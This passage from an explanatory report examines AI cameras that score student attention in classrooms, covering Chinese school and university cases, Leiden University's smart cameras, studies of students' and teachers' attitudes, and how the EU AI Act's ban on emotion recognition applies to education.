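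The principal defended the system by comparing it to an assistant for the teacher. After heavy criticism, the vice principal told Sixth Tone that the school had updated it to stop evaluating expressions, and that students would lose points only if the camera caught them lying on their desks. The school kept the cameras but dropped the most speculative part of the scoring.

Sixth Tone also visited Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, one of seven schools testing a rival product from Hanwang. A camera above the blackboard photographed the whole class once a second. Software identified each face and classified the student as listening, answering a question, writing, interacting with others or sleeping. It used these labels to calculate a weekly score that teachers and parents could look up in an app. Niulanshan had not told its 3,300 students about the system. One of them found out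 when he recognised the school's uniform in a photograph online, in which the software had drawn coloured boxes around students' faces with labels such as "Focused" and "Distracted".

These cases call for some caution because foreign reporters were eager for such stories. Monash Lens' *The future of EdTech in schools?* (2019) warned that many Chinese examples had turned out to be limited to one or two schools, or to be sales pitches or misreporting of fairly simple technology. The Hanwang system was certainly small. The company hoped to reach 100 schools by the end of 2019, but none of the seven pilot schools had paid for it. Niulanshan's principal called it "not very useful" and said he had allowed it because the manager in charge was a former pupil. The accounts of how the two systems worked are more reliable, since Sixth Tone drew them from students, staff and the company.

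### A lasting record with a name on it

Hanwang's system turned classroom monitoring into a behavioural profile of each student. It took 2,400 photographs in a 40-minute lesson, which comes to 120,000 behaviour labels for a class of 50. Because the software had matched each face to a student, it could add up each student's labels week after week. The company's manager, Zhang Haopeng, showed a reporter one student's page. It recorded the student as focusing for 94.08 per cent of class time, against a grade average of 84.64 per cent, writing for 4.65 per cent, and answering one question in English.

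Profiles of this kind have existed, and adults used them to look up individual children. There is much less evidence about what happened to the profiles afterwards. The student who recognised his school's uniform feared that his score would one day affect whether he got into the university he wanted, but nobody has reported a case of this.

Keeping a record for a long time can itself be harmful. *Studying under Surveillance*, an article by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, describes STEER, a British company whose software tracks pupils' wellbeing without cameras. Parents objected that it was excessive for a school to build a ten-year record of a child's social and emotional development. The company replied that it kept the data so that it could give them to each pupil at 16, as an asset the pupil would own. Britain's data protection regulator found that STEER and the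 schools using it were probably breaking data protection law, but Privacy International knows of no public enforcement.

Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn, two researchers at Monash University, argue in *Facial recognition technology in schools* (2020) that some students need to be able to hide a little. A student who is unsure of their identity or finds school hard may cope by sitting at the back and not being noticed, and constant identification takes that option away. The argument is plausible, particularly for teenagers, but it is a prediction based on what is known about school life, and the two researchers did not study students under such a system. It applies fully only where the software identifies each student, and much less where it only counts them.

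### The teacher is already watching

Supporters of the cameras reply that teachers watch their classes all day and always have. Zhang reminded his interviewer that observers used to sit at the back of classrooms taking notes, and said, "We just replaced them with a camera."

The reply is partly persuasive, because teachers do form opinions about who is paying attention, write them into school reports and sometimes act on them unfairly. Zhang also claimed that teachers mostly notice the cleverest and the naughtiest students, while a camera also covers the students in between. A camera record could help a student whom a teacher wrongly accused of never taking part.

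Andrejevic and Selwyn identify three things that automated watching adds: it stores what it captures, runs in one direction, and works on a scale that no person could manage. In a classroom, storage probably matters most, because a manager who has never met the students can search a database for every yawn in a term and rank the students by how often they yawned.

One-way monitoring also takes away students' chance to respond. Students who see a teacher looking at them can sit up, ask a question or explain afterwards that they slept badly, but students at Niulanshan could only guess what the cameras were for. Once the data leave the classroom, they are separated from what the teacher knows about the students, a problem Privacy International calls "context collapse".

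These objections apply much less to a live figure for the whole class, which only the teacher sees and the system then deletes.

### When a guess becomes a fact

Software can detect a lowered head but has to guess at the attitude behind it. Reporting that guess as a label or number, such as "distracted" or "94.08 per cent", makes it look like a finding and gives no sign that the software is often wrong. Zhang unintentionally demonstrated the problem while reading out the student's report. From the single answer in English, he concluded that "this student doesn't like to answer questions" and that perhaps the parents and teacher should do something. The student might equally have been shy, or have repeatedly raised a hand without being called on.

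Privacy International expects school staff to accept such conclusions too readily. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine's output automation bias, and researchers have studied it since the 1990s in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. Companies often make the problem worse by refusing, on commercial grounds, to explain their software, so schools cannot check whether it works badly for some of their students. Andrejevic and Selwyn add that people will act on a system they believe in even if it is inaccurate. They expect the worst results for students who do not fit standard categories, including queer and trans students and students from ethnic minorities.

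The few staff reporters have interviewed did not behave like this. Guo Yuzhuo, a teacher at Niulanshan, checked the weekly reports only occasionally and wanted to know what the numbers meant. A philosophy lecturer who spoke to China Newsweek under the name Liu Han said that his university's system could flag someone playing a game on a phone held sideways, but a teacher still had to go and check. The system could not distinguish a student taking notes on a laptop from one doing something else.

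However, a system can present guesses as facts even if teachers don't believe them. Students at Hangzhou No. 11 said the software calculated a score and displayed it on the wall, so the whole class saw the label before anyone could question it. No published case shows a teacher or manager punishing a student because of a wrong attention estimate, but such a case would be hard to detect, since the student would have to learn what the software had concluded and then prove it wrong.

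Andrejevic and Selwyn also worry that teachers who rely on automated judgements will get worse at recognising for themselves what students need. Nobody appears to have tested this in classrooms with engagement dashboards.

### Grades, discipline and staff appraisal

Function creep is tempting because institutions pay most of the cost upfront. Once they have cameras, a network and a database, adding a new use may only require changing a software setting or giving more people access. Andrejevic and Selwyn expect one automated step to lead to the next, because large amounts of data need automatic analysis, which in turn encourages automatic decisions. Their example is a school that introduces facial recognition for attendance, extends it to lunch payments and then starts using it to read expressions.

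A Beijing Youth Daily commentary argues that smart classrooms are now used more for control than for teaching because control is easier. Using them to improve teaching requires lecturers to redesign their courses and universities to change how they assess students, while counting absences and lowered heads is simple and suits managers who want to look strict. The commentary adds that there are still no clear rules about who may collect such data, who may see them and how long anyone may keep them.

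The best-documented case is Leiden University in the Netherlands, although its cameras counted people and did not estimate engagement. In November 2021, the university newspaper, Mare, reported that the university had placed smart cameras at the entrances to its buildings and lecture halls (Kloosterman and Reid, 2021, *Suddenly there are smart cameras everywhere (and they see everything)*). The cameras had been there for a year before the university told staff and students, which it did while the reporters were waiting for its comments. Mare later reported that there were 371 cameras, at 600 euros each, and that they supplied figures to a dashboard.

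Leiden University said the cameras were for counting people under the coronavirus rules. It insisted that it had configured them so that nobody was visible, and that it had no interest in doing more (Leiden University, 2021). Documents it later released gave a different picture of its plans. *The reconstruction of #Cameragate* (Kloosterman and Reid, 2022) found that the university had been planning an extensive sensor system since 2019 and bought the cameras "urgently" during the pandemic to enforce the rules. The university then hardly used them for that purpose, intended to keep them afterwards, and had disregarded advice from its data protection officers.

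Critics were more worried about what the cameras could do next. Mare's opinion piece *Smart cameras have no place on campus* pointed out that the cameras could track people's gender, where they walked and where they looked, and that the university's services department had admitted that management could extend the functions. There is no evidence that Leiden ever extended them. The case does show a milder form of function creep, in which an institution cites an emergency to justify equipment that it plans to use for something else.

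In classrooms, the spread of engagement measures into staff appraisal has gone furthest. Students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University told Sixth Tone that academic staff had indicated heads-up rates, interaction and front-row seating were becoming part of teachers' evaluations and could affect how classes ranked against each other. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit with published rules. Wuhan University's School of Urban Design gives attendance and heads-up rates a weight of 30 per cent when it assesses teaching quality, and a lecturer who finishes in the university's bottom ten twice in a row may not lead a course the following term. Human inspectors collect those figures, and the rule predates the debate over the Nanjing system, but heads-up rates measured by cameras could easily be used in the same assessment.

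Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, found that over the winter break her university had installed a system that recorded whether teachers as well as students arrived on time. At first, any staff member who logged in could look up every instructor's records. After strong objections, the university limited access to teachers and senior administrators.

Zhang Yang, a pseudonym for an associate professor at a leading university in Shaanxi province, told China Newsweek that cameras had covered all the university's multimedia classrooms for several years. He said the university uses the figures from them to study teaching and has made no rule linking them to pay, promotion or students' marks.

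For students, the evidence of function creep into marks and discipline is thinner. At Nanjing, the only clear statement that camera data would affect marks came from the teacher whom the university contradicted. At Hangzhou No. 11 the software deducted points, but that was its purpose from the start. The closest parallel is in the United States, where schools monitor what pupils do on their computers. Schools say the software is for safety, but Privacy International cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey which found that they used it more often for discipline. The survey shows how schools use monitoring data, but because the software tracks screens rather than faces, it doesn't show how often this happens with cameras.

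### Performing for the camera

People who know a machine is scoring them can change what it records without changing anything else. A student at Hangzhou No. 11 told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn in class in case they lost points. Staying awake took all their effort, and between lessons they stayed in the room. "We all collapse on the desks, sleeping," he said.

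The heads-up rate is easier to fake, because students only have to look up. Ma Xiaolong, a commentator at The Beijing News, recalls a 2025 magazine investigation in which students at various universities said they had been told to keep their heads up whatever happened, because the cameras were filming. Some years earlier, Andrejevic and Selwyn had imagined something similar. Research had linked a dimpling of the mouth to learning, and they pictured cynical students practicing that expression until they could do it perfectly.

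Teachers also change their behavior under observation. Han Yanyan, the lecturer who gave up her jokes and kept close to the textbook, told Sixth Tone that she did not know what the system stored or whether it would feed into her annual review. "I couldn't leave evidence of things I might not have done well," she said. She weighed every sentence in case the system flagged it as off-topic, and a 90-minute class tired her much faster than usual. Nobody had told her to avoid jokes; she became cautious because of the uncertainty. A system that could flag "sensitive words", as the Nanjing one reportedly could, would give lecturers in politics or history more reason to be cautious.

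Hu Lin, a law professor in Shanghai, compared the effect to the panopticon, a circular prison designed so that inmates cannot tell when the single guard is watching them and must behave as if he always is. Hanwang's Zhang was unconcerned, because he doubted that anyone could pretend to listen for eight hours a day and thought the pretence might turn into a real habit. Liu Han, the philosophy lecturer, disagrees. He thinks students who work only because of outside rewards and punishments find it harder to develop the habit for themselves, and may conclude that they need not study when nobody is checking.

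There are now enough accounts from different places to show that some people perform for the camera, but how common this is and how long it lasts are unknown. Han's own anxiety eased after some months, once she saw that nobody had disciplined her colleagues over the data. She described the system as "lots of thunder but little rain", though she still could not ignore the cameras. Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 99 articles in *Smart technology in the classroom* and found that work on monitoring technology in schools concentrated on its innovative uses and paid comparatively little attention to the side-effects of constant monitoring. They also found older studies of ordinary security cameras in which pupils compared their school to a prison, and some suspected hidden cameras in the toilets.

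### Why students find it hard to refuse

Students have to attend class, so they cannot avoid the cameras there the way a shopper can avoid a shop's. The people who run the cameras also mark students' work, write their references and can expel them. Hu Lin told Sixth Tone that parents would not risk their children's futures by standing up to a school, which leaves the students in the weakest position.

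The technology makes refusing harder still. Andrejevic and Selwyn point out that students can choose what to post on social media but cannot leave their faces at home, and most school dress codes forbid covering them. An opt-out does not solve the problem either, because a facial recognition system has to scan a student's face before it can recognise somebody who has opted out. (A seating area outside the camera's view would avoid this, at the price of marking out everyone who sits there.)

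Students also cannot refuse a system they have not heard of. At Niulanshan, Guo said the school would tell parents "when it's time to do so", because it wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant parents. Hanwang's manager told Sixth Tone that nobody could use the system without students' consent, but a company technician who installed it said the company only suggested that schools get consent and could do nothing if they ignored the suggestion. China's national rules on personal data have since become much stricter, but Han and Lin both learned about their universities' systems only after the equipment was in place. Ma notes that universities in these disputes often follow all the procurement rules without asking staff and students.

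Secret installation and the lack of real choice are among the best-documented harms, with cases at Niulanshan, at Leiden and at universities in southern China and Anhui. It is less certain that fear of reprisals keeps students quiet, because students who are afraid to speak up rarely talk to reporters. Some students have resisted indirectly. According to Zhang, students at a school in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, unplugged Hanwang's cameras before their final exams.

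Students have had more success when they objected together and in public. Within days of the outcry at Nanjing, the university announced that it no longer counted raised heads. In Leiden, students organised a walkout on 7 December 2021 and planned to block the entrances to a building, and a second protest followed in The Hague. Mare's *Cameragate protests, an urgent letter and a concerned minister* reported that, around the same time, some of the cameras were found to be still reachable on the public internet, after the board had assured everyone that it had raised their privacy setting to the highest level.

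That month the university temporarily switched off the devices. Leiden University (2022) then hired security testers to try to break into the system and promised a separate privacy report before it made a decision. In February 2023 it permanently abandoned the cameras after its University Council advised that the risk to the privacy of students and employees was too great, according to NL Times' *Leiden University stops using smart cameras over privacy concerns* (2023). Utrecht University also ended a similar pilot, with cameras that it said stored only numbers, according to DUB's *UU aborts camera project following outcry over 'spy cameras' in Leiden*.

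## What do students and teachers say when researchers ask them?

Most students who appear in news reports about classroom cameras had a complaint. Researchers have also questioned people without one, and their answers are more mixed. Students tend to dislike a system that watches each of them individually, but many would accept one that tells a lecturer how the class as a whole is doing. Almost all of those questioned were judging a system they had only seen in a video or drawing, or heard described.

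### An experiment with 132 Australian students

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the most detailed measurements, in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*. They recruited 132 students at Australian universities through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them six short videos. Each video showed a student's screen during a learning task, with a system that offered help either through a hint on the screen or through an alert that a teacher would soon come over. In four videos, the researchers told students that AI was following their gaze to detect attention or analysing their face to detect emotion. The other two did not mention sensing.

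After each video, the students rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average ratings changed sharply once they knew about the sensing.

| Statement, in brief | Sensing not mentioned | Sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It would make learning easier (efficiency) | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| It would meet my individual needs | 3.59 | 2.63 |
| It would help me get better grades | 3.50 | 2.66 |
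| It would distract me | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| It is uncomfortable to think that it observes me | 3.26 | 4.33 |
| It would help so much that I don't really learn | 3.08 | 3.12 |

The tool offered the same help in both cases, but students who had expected it to be useful now expected it to hinder them. The last statement, which concerns the help itself, is the only one of the 12 whose rating did not change significantly, so the students were probably not just giving everything lower ratings.

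Han and colleagues found no significant difference between students' responses to gaze tracking and emotion detection on any statement. Discomfort averaged 4.34 for gaze tracking and 4.31 for emotion detection. The researchers had expected students to prefer gaze tracking, because it records something visible and attention has a clearer link to learning than emotion does.

The form of help mattered more. Even when nobody had mentioned sensing, an alert that a teacher was coming produced an anxiety rating of 3.84, almost as high as the 3.93 for a hint based on sensing. A teacher summoned by sensing produced the highest rating, 4.50. Students' written comments help explain these ratings. They did not want a machine to decide that they needed help, and 25 of them mentioned embarrassment or being judged by others. This matters for dashboards that single out individuals, because a teacher who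 acts on a flag has to walk over to that student's desk.

In the same comments, 78 students described anxiety or discomfort about being constantly observed, and 58 doubted that the software would interpret them correctly. One said they would come to class in a mask and sunglasses, or stay away. Another expected to "act and force myself to look more attentive", much as pupils in Hangzhou described doing. A student on the autism spectrum pointed out that their facial expressions and eye contact would attract unnecessary attention. Another said they could look angry when concentrating, and mistaking concentration for anger is one of the errors psychologists would predict.

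The researchers then showed students six ethical concerns two at a time and asked which of each pair worried them more. Students chose autonomy, which here meant a choice about whether and how the technology is used, in about 78 per cent of its comparisons. They chose privacy, meaning control over their own information, in 70 per cent. They chose transparency, accuracy, fairness and benefit to learning between 36 and 41 per cent of the time each.

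Fairness came last, although face-analysis software has made more mistakes about some groups than others. Han and colleagues suggest that students may not know about these errors, or may have cared more about avoiding the sensing altogether. Answers to a separate set of questions support the second explanation. Students worried little about missing out on such a system, and more that it would ignore their own pace of learning. They also worried more about teachers and others learning about their emotions than about a data breach.

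The experiment may have exaggerated the effect of disclosing the sensing, because students always saw the two videos without sensing first. This gave them a more pleasant baseline for judging the other videos, and some may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. The four sensing videos were shown in random order, so this problem does not affect the comparison between gaze and emotion.

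The students were also imagining a system on their own screen rather than a camera on the wall. A wall camera might bother them less because it is further away, or more because they cannot cover it or switch it off. All four sensing videos showed a system that picked out one student, so the experiment provides little evidence about a display that shows a lecturer one figure for the whole class.

### When students accept data with their name on it

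An earlier American study, *An Instructor is [already] able to keep track of 30 students* (Ngoon, Kovalev and colleagues, 2023), reports interviews with 14 undergraduates from 11 universities. The researchers, three of whom had helped to design EduSense, showed each student 27 storyboards (short comic strips) about imagined uses of sensors in university classes. The storyboards varied who the data would identify and what would happen as a result.

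Some storyboards showed data that identified individuals, while others showed data only about a group or the whole class. Some uses affected students directly, such as an instructor using a camera to find and call on whoever participated least. Others affected students indirectly, such as a school using camera data to evaluate its teachers. The researchers asked students to assume that everybody had consented, the technology worked and the data were secure, so the objections that remained would apply even to a system that met those conditions.

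Students generally preferred data about groups or the whole class, as the researchers had expected, but some made exceptions. One student thought it could help if a professor's data confirmed her own suspicion that she was not doing well. Others would accept this only from an instructor they already knew. One argued that an instructor who needs a sensor to notice a week of disengagement is not close enough to the student to raise the matter.

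Some students also accepted the use of identifiable data to reward effort, for instance with extra credit. They thought a system might give quiet students a reason to join in and would be more objective than a professor's impression of who speaks up most. They objected most strongly to the possibility of losing marks, or of an instructor or institution using the data to exert authority. In practice, rewards and penalties may be hard to separate, because extra marks for some students leave the others relatively worse off, and an institution can use a record of effort to find students who made none.

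Many students doubted that anyone can measure engagement. One called it "a subjective statistic", and another said that a raised hand does not prove that somebody is paying attention. They also thought they were entitled to disengage. One explained that a student who sits away from the front may have decided that she is not ready to be fully engaged that day. A low score would accurately reflect that decision, but she would consider it none of the lecturer's business.

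The students distinguished between recording an action and guessing at a state of mind. One said that taking attendance or counting raised hands requires only a single observation, whereas gaze tracking is an attempt to work out what is happening inside someone's head. Students found gaze tracking and facial analysis especially contentious, which may explain why Han and colleagues' participants rated the two alike.

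One student's opinion of microphones also depended on what they were for. The student disliked the idea of using them to let an instructor monitor group discussions, but liked the idea of using them to alert the instructor when students were confused.

Several students in the study by Ngoon and colleagues thought the technology was unnecessary because an instructor can already keep track of about 30 people, though some thought it would be more useful in large lectures. The students also assumed that university instructors are trained to teach, which the researchers say is rarely true, so they may have underestimated how much help lecturers need. The 14 participants were mostly computing students in a research programme, and other undergraduates might know less about sensors and trust researchers less.

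### Students who minded less

Students interviewed in Mexico were much more positive. For *Students' Ethical, Privacy, Design, and Cultural Perspectives on Visualizing Cognitive-Affective States* (2024), Corza-Vargas, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues asked 12 computer science students at the National Autonomous University about software that would estimate emotions such as boredom and frustration during online classes. Nine said they would be comfortable with it, two were neutral and one was uncomfortable. Eleven thought it would be useful for teachers to see these emotions, and the twelfth said "maybe".

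The question about comfort specified that the purpose was to assess the class atmosphere. Seven of the 12 had no privacy concerns as long as the purpose was clearly explained and teachers kept to it. Three students worried that teachers would prejudge them, which was the most common ethical concern. One proposed showing only how many people felt each emotion, and another wanted the system to delete the data as soon as class ended.

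Corza-Vargas and colleagues attribute the response partly to students' trust in their university, but they also suspect that the students were overconfident and had limited awareness of the risks. Ten of the 12 students were men, and all had some knowledge of AI.

Students objected less to sharing gaze data than video in a study by a team from Bangladesh and the United States. *Augmenting Online Classes with an Attention Tracking Tool May Improve Student Engagement* (Sen Sharma, Amin and Fuad, 2022) describes a tool that runs in a student's browser and sends only the coordinates of where the student is looking. A server would combine these into a score for the class and alert the teacher if the score fell too low. Of the 31 students who tried the gaze tracker, 18 were reluctant to share video of themselves in online classes, but only two objected to sharing gaze data.

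Gaze tracking made Han and colleagues' participants very uncomfortable. The 31 students here reacted differently, but they knew that no teacher would see an individual's gaze, and they had tried the tracker themselves. They were also speaking to the people who had built it, which may have made them more polite. Even so, some worried that a teacher would think poorly of a class with a low score, and that this could affect everyone's grades.

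Wang, Jing and colleagues (2020), in *Sensing Affect to Empower Students*, surveyed 301 people who were taking or had taken an online computing degree in the United States. They described a voluntary scheme in which students would share their feelings about a course, along with data on movement and stress from a wearable sensor. The respondents clearly distinguished between possible uses:

- 78 per cent thought their university should use the data to improve future classes.
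- 46 per cent thought it should use them to evaluate instructors.
- 35 per cent thought it should use them to monitor each student's progress.

Among those willing to share their data, only 12 per cent would let the university identify individuals from them. Two-thirds wanted to share anonymously, and the rest only as part of a total. About 56 per cent of all respondents had at least some concerns. Of these, 68 per cent mentioned function creep, the most common worry, and slightly fewer mentioned security.

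### Pupils, teachers and trust

Two research groups have asked school pupils about automated judgements. *The Peer Data Labelling System (PDLS)* (Parsonage, Horton and Read, 2023) describes a method developed in Britain in which pupils label each other's engagement. One pupil worked on a cryptography task at a computer while a classmate watched and recorded every change between "engaged" and "disengaged". The researchers aimed to produce examples for training software without losing the context that a classmate understands.

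*Camera-Based AI in UK Classrooms* (2026), a review of the British evidence by the technology company Constructor, reports that 23 pupils aged 11 and 12 told researchers they had more confidence in a classmate's judgement than in a possible automated system. Constructor found no British school or university routinely using AI cameras to score engagement, so the pupils were comparing a familiar kind of judgement with one they had probably never experienced.

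A pupil could reasonably believe that a friend judges more accurately than a camera and still not want the class to see either assessment. One of the Australian students feared that a visible flag would make struggling students easier to identify and lead to bullying.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026) compared, theme by theme, how 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany responded to storyboards about AI learning software. The groups disagreed about how far to trust AI, the social and emotional side of learning with it, and sharing data. Their preferences depended heavily on how well teachers and students got on outside the software.

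Nagashima and colleagues studied tutoring software, not cameras, but trust probably matters for cameras too. They cite earlier research suggesting that school pupils come to trust a teacher by seeing them every day and feeling that the teacher cares, while university students rely more on a lecturer's expertise. A pupil who would let a favourite teacher see a dashboard has not necessarily agreed to let the head teacher see it.

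Researchers have asked teachers about classroom cameras less often than students, and teachers' answers depend on whom the system observes. Before designing their tool, Sen Sharma and colleagues consulted 12 university teachers who had taught online during the pandemic. All of them wanted some way to gauge engagement, and they imagined a system that would give them information about their students. They said that when they asked "Are you guys with me?", mainly the strongest students answered.

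Teachers are more wary of AI that observes their own work. In a survey reported in *ClassMind* (2025), a paper on AI for classroom observation, 92 per cent of teachers had used AI of some kind, but 52 per cent were at least uncomfortable with AI analysing their interactions with students. Privacy was the most common concern, at 68 per cent, followed closely by AI's lack of human nuance. Still, 72 per cent valued the time it could save and 59 per cent valued the immediate feedback.

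In the *ClassMind* survey, principals and other administrators, heads of department or instructional coaches carried out 90 per cent of classroom observations. An AI observer would therefore join a process that managers already largely run. Some Chinese lecturers told reporters that they feared the cameras for this reason, but the survey figures do not show whether it caused the surveyed teachers' discomfort.

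Students mostly share teachers' objections to automated appraisal. In Ngoon and colleagues' interviews, every reaction to the idea of evaluating teaching with sensors was negative. Students worried that lecturers would all start teaching the same way or learn to game the measure. They preferred student surveys, though they knew these can be biased. One thought the purpose of such a survey was to capture students' perceptions. One of Wang and colleagues' respondents said that a student's bad mood may have nothing to do with the teacher.

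### Where the answers agree

The studies differ in country, method and the kind of system they describe, so their subjects and broad results can be compared, but not their percentages.

| Study | Whom they asked | What these people judged | Had they used it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 132 university students, Australia | Gaze or emotion sensing that triggers help for one student | No | Strongly negative |
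| Ngoon and colleagues | 14 undergraduates, United States | 27 imagined uses of classroom sensors | No | Mixed, depending on purpose |
| Corza-Vargas and colleagues | 12 undergraduates, Mexico | Emotion estimates in online classes | No | Mostly comfortable |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | 31 undergraduates | Gaze data combined into a class score | Briefly (the tracker only) | Two objected to sharing gaze data |
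| Wang and colleagues | 301 online students, mostly in the United States | Feelings and body data shared to improve courses | No | Favourable for improving courses, much less so for monitoring individuals |
| Parsonage and colleagues | 23 pupils aged 11 and 12, Britain | Automated engagement monitoring | No | Trusted classmates' judgement more |

Some objections recur even among students who were otherwise relaxed. Students in Australia, Mexico and the United States feared that a teacher would judge them on a wrong or incomplete reading. Students in both the Mexican interviews and the American survey worried that their data would be used for a new purpose. In several studies, students suggested without prompting that reports cover the class instead of individuals.

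Students were more willing to contribute data for improving a course than for checking on them, and more willing when they knew the teacher or trusted the institution. Because their answers depended on these circumstances, it is risky to quote any of these studies as proof that students accept or reject classroom cameras in general.

It is harder to say how much age or culture matters. The Mexican students were far more comfortable than the Australian ones, but they were interviewed instead of surveyed anonymously online, and they were asked a different question, about a system meant to help the whole class. None of the researchers asked school pupils and university students the same questions. One Australian student did object to automatic help because university students are adults, an objection that would not apply to a 12-year-old.

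### What people say and what they do

Surveys of privacy attitudes can mislead because people often express strong concerns and then give their data away, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Ngoon and colleagues cite a study in which students found online tracking "creepy" in the abstract but installed a tool that monitored their web browsing in return for course credit.

Ngoon and colleagues suggest that people may start with an instinctive dislike of classroom sensors and then weigh it against the benefits. Their interviewees seemed likely to do this. One student would choose a class without sensors over an equally attractive class with them, but would still take a course he really wanted if it had them. Another said she would consent at a prestigious university but refuse at an ordinary one.

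Attendance at a monitored lecture is weak evidence that students approve of the cameras, and it doesn't show that their concerns are insincere. A student who enrols despite the cameras may simply want the course more than she minds them, and if the course is compulsory, her enrolment doesn't show even that. Students also often lack the information to make a considered choice. In the earlier studies of learning analytics that Ngoon and colleagues review, most students did not know the full extent of what their institutions collected.

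The few people who have tried related systems describe them slightly differently from those who only imagined them. Before their survey, Wang and colleagues asked 11 students in lectures of 200 and 350 people to wear a wristband that recorded signals from the body in at least four sessions. In the ten usable interviews, one student said the wristband had not distracted him because it had no screen and soon became uninteresting, while another had been embarrassed by its bulk. All ten doubted that it could reveal their emotions about the class. One explained, "Maybe I wasn't upset about the class, I was just upset that day."

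*Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025) describes a small trial in an English language arts class, where students looked at records of how their eyes had moved while they read. The students used the displays to understand their successes and mistakes. Both they and their teacher found the displays valuable, although the teacher thought there was too much data. These students benefited directly from seeing their data, whereas students filmed by wall cameras usually never see theirs.

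Experience with monitoring does not always reassure people. Wang and colleagues mention research by Aslan and co-authors in which some students were uncomfortable with instructors monitoring their engagement.

None of these studies followed students through a term with a camera-based dashboard. Interviews about storyboards cannot show whether discomfort fades, as it partly did for the Chinese lecturer Han Yanyan, or whether students keep acting for the camera after they stop noticing it. They also cannot show how people react to a wrong flag, or to learning that managers can now see data the university had promised not to show them. Trials of working systems probably missed the students with the strongest objections, because the students who wore the wristbands had volunteered.

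## What do the law and research codes require?

The students in these studies cared most about whether a system would judge them individually and what the consequences would be. Under European Union law, the first question is what the software infers about the people it films, and a school can break the law even if its dashboard shows no names. Elsewhere, most rules on cameras in schools concern facial recognition, so they often do not cover software that estimates attention without identifying anyone.

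### The EU ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans selling, introducing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies, which include most schools.

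Two days later, the European Commission published its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the best evidence of how regulators will read the ban. The Commission justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that students and workers are in a poor position to object. Mateusz Kupiec adds in *Teaching without emotions* that a probabilistic claim about a student's inner state directly affects the student's daily life and is especially easy to misuse.

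The ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age, and online teaching as well as classrooms. It also protects teachers, because the classroom is their workplace. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use the same app.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices, and limits "safety" to protecting life and health. Helping students with autism can qualify, but measuring pupils' wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their learning does not, nor does looking for signs of depression. An employer may detect a lack of concentration in someone operating dangerous machinery, provided it does not use the data to assess their work. A vocational school might make the same argument about its workshop, but an ordinary lecture involves no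 such danger.

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a study like the one in Tübingen could probably still go ahead, subject to data protection law and ethics review. A university could not rely on this exemption if it ran the same software on its ordinary lectures to give staff feedback.

### Does attention count as an emotion?

Engagement dashboards report attention, or a figure most readers will take for attention. Few claim to detect joy or sadness, so the ban's reach depends heavily on whether attention counts as an emotion.

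The text of the Act leaves open whether attention counts as an emotion. Its introductory recitals list emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement, whereas psychologists usually treat attention as a mental process. A vendor could argue that a student can attend closely to a lecture without feeling anything in particular about it.

The Commission reads the ban more widely. It wants regulators to interpret "emotions" broadly, including intentions, and warns developers not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. One of its examples of a prohibited practice is an education institution using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. This leaves the vendor a little room, because the example assumes that the system already counts as emotion recognition. But the guidelines also list monitoring learners' attention or engagement as a typical use of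 emotion recognition in education, which suggests that the Commission does not separate the two. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes the same view. Its *Prohibited practices* lists an AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers under emotion recognition.

Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on this, schools should assume they are not allowed to display attention or engagement scores that software derives from faces, posture or gaze.

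The ban does not cover measuring gaze or posture alone. The Act leaves out "readily apparent" expressions, gestures and movements unless somebody uses them to infer emotions or intentions. Software may detect a smile but may not infer that the person is happy. The Commission also allows a university to track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden material, but the ban would apply if the same software were also used to detect anxiety. The American students whom Ngoon and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction.

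The Act does not treat detecting fatigue as emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state. Software could therefore apparently flag a student with a lowered head as asleep, but not as bored. The ban covers software that infers boredom from how students type, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic and so counts as biometric data. It does not cover software that infers boredom from the words they type in a course forum, because text is not biometric data.

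Reporting results only for the whole class does not necessarily avoid the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. The Commission concludes that a crowd-control system that analyses the general noise and mood in a place does not infer the emotions of any particular person. A system that looks for many angry faces does infer individuals' emotions, and normally escapes the ban only because its operators do not use it in workplaces or schools. By the same reasoning, a class average of boredom calculated from estimates for each student would fall under the ban. A measure that exists only for the group, such as how far students turn their heads at the same moment, is more likely to escape it, although a vendor who called the result "attention" would weaken the argument.

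### Duties that now start in December 2027

The Act also classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", which it regulates but does not ban. Developers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. Institutions that use them must assign competent people to oversee them and, in many cases, tell the people affected. The category includes four uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests.

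A display that only gives a teacher feedback doesn't clearly fit any of these, but an institution could make it high-risk by how it uses it. A university that turned head direction into a participation mark would be evaluating learning outcomes. If a university used the display to appraise lecturers, as some Chinese universities use heads-up rates, the display would come under a separate heading for systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Wall cameras that identify students by their faces would probably count as remote biometric identification, which is also high-risk.

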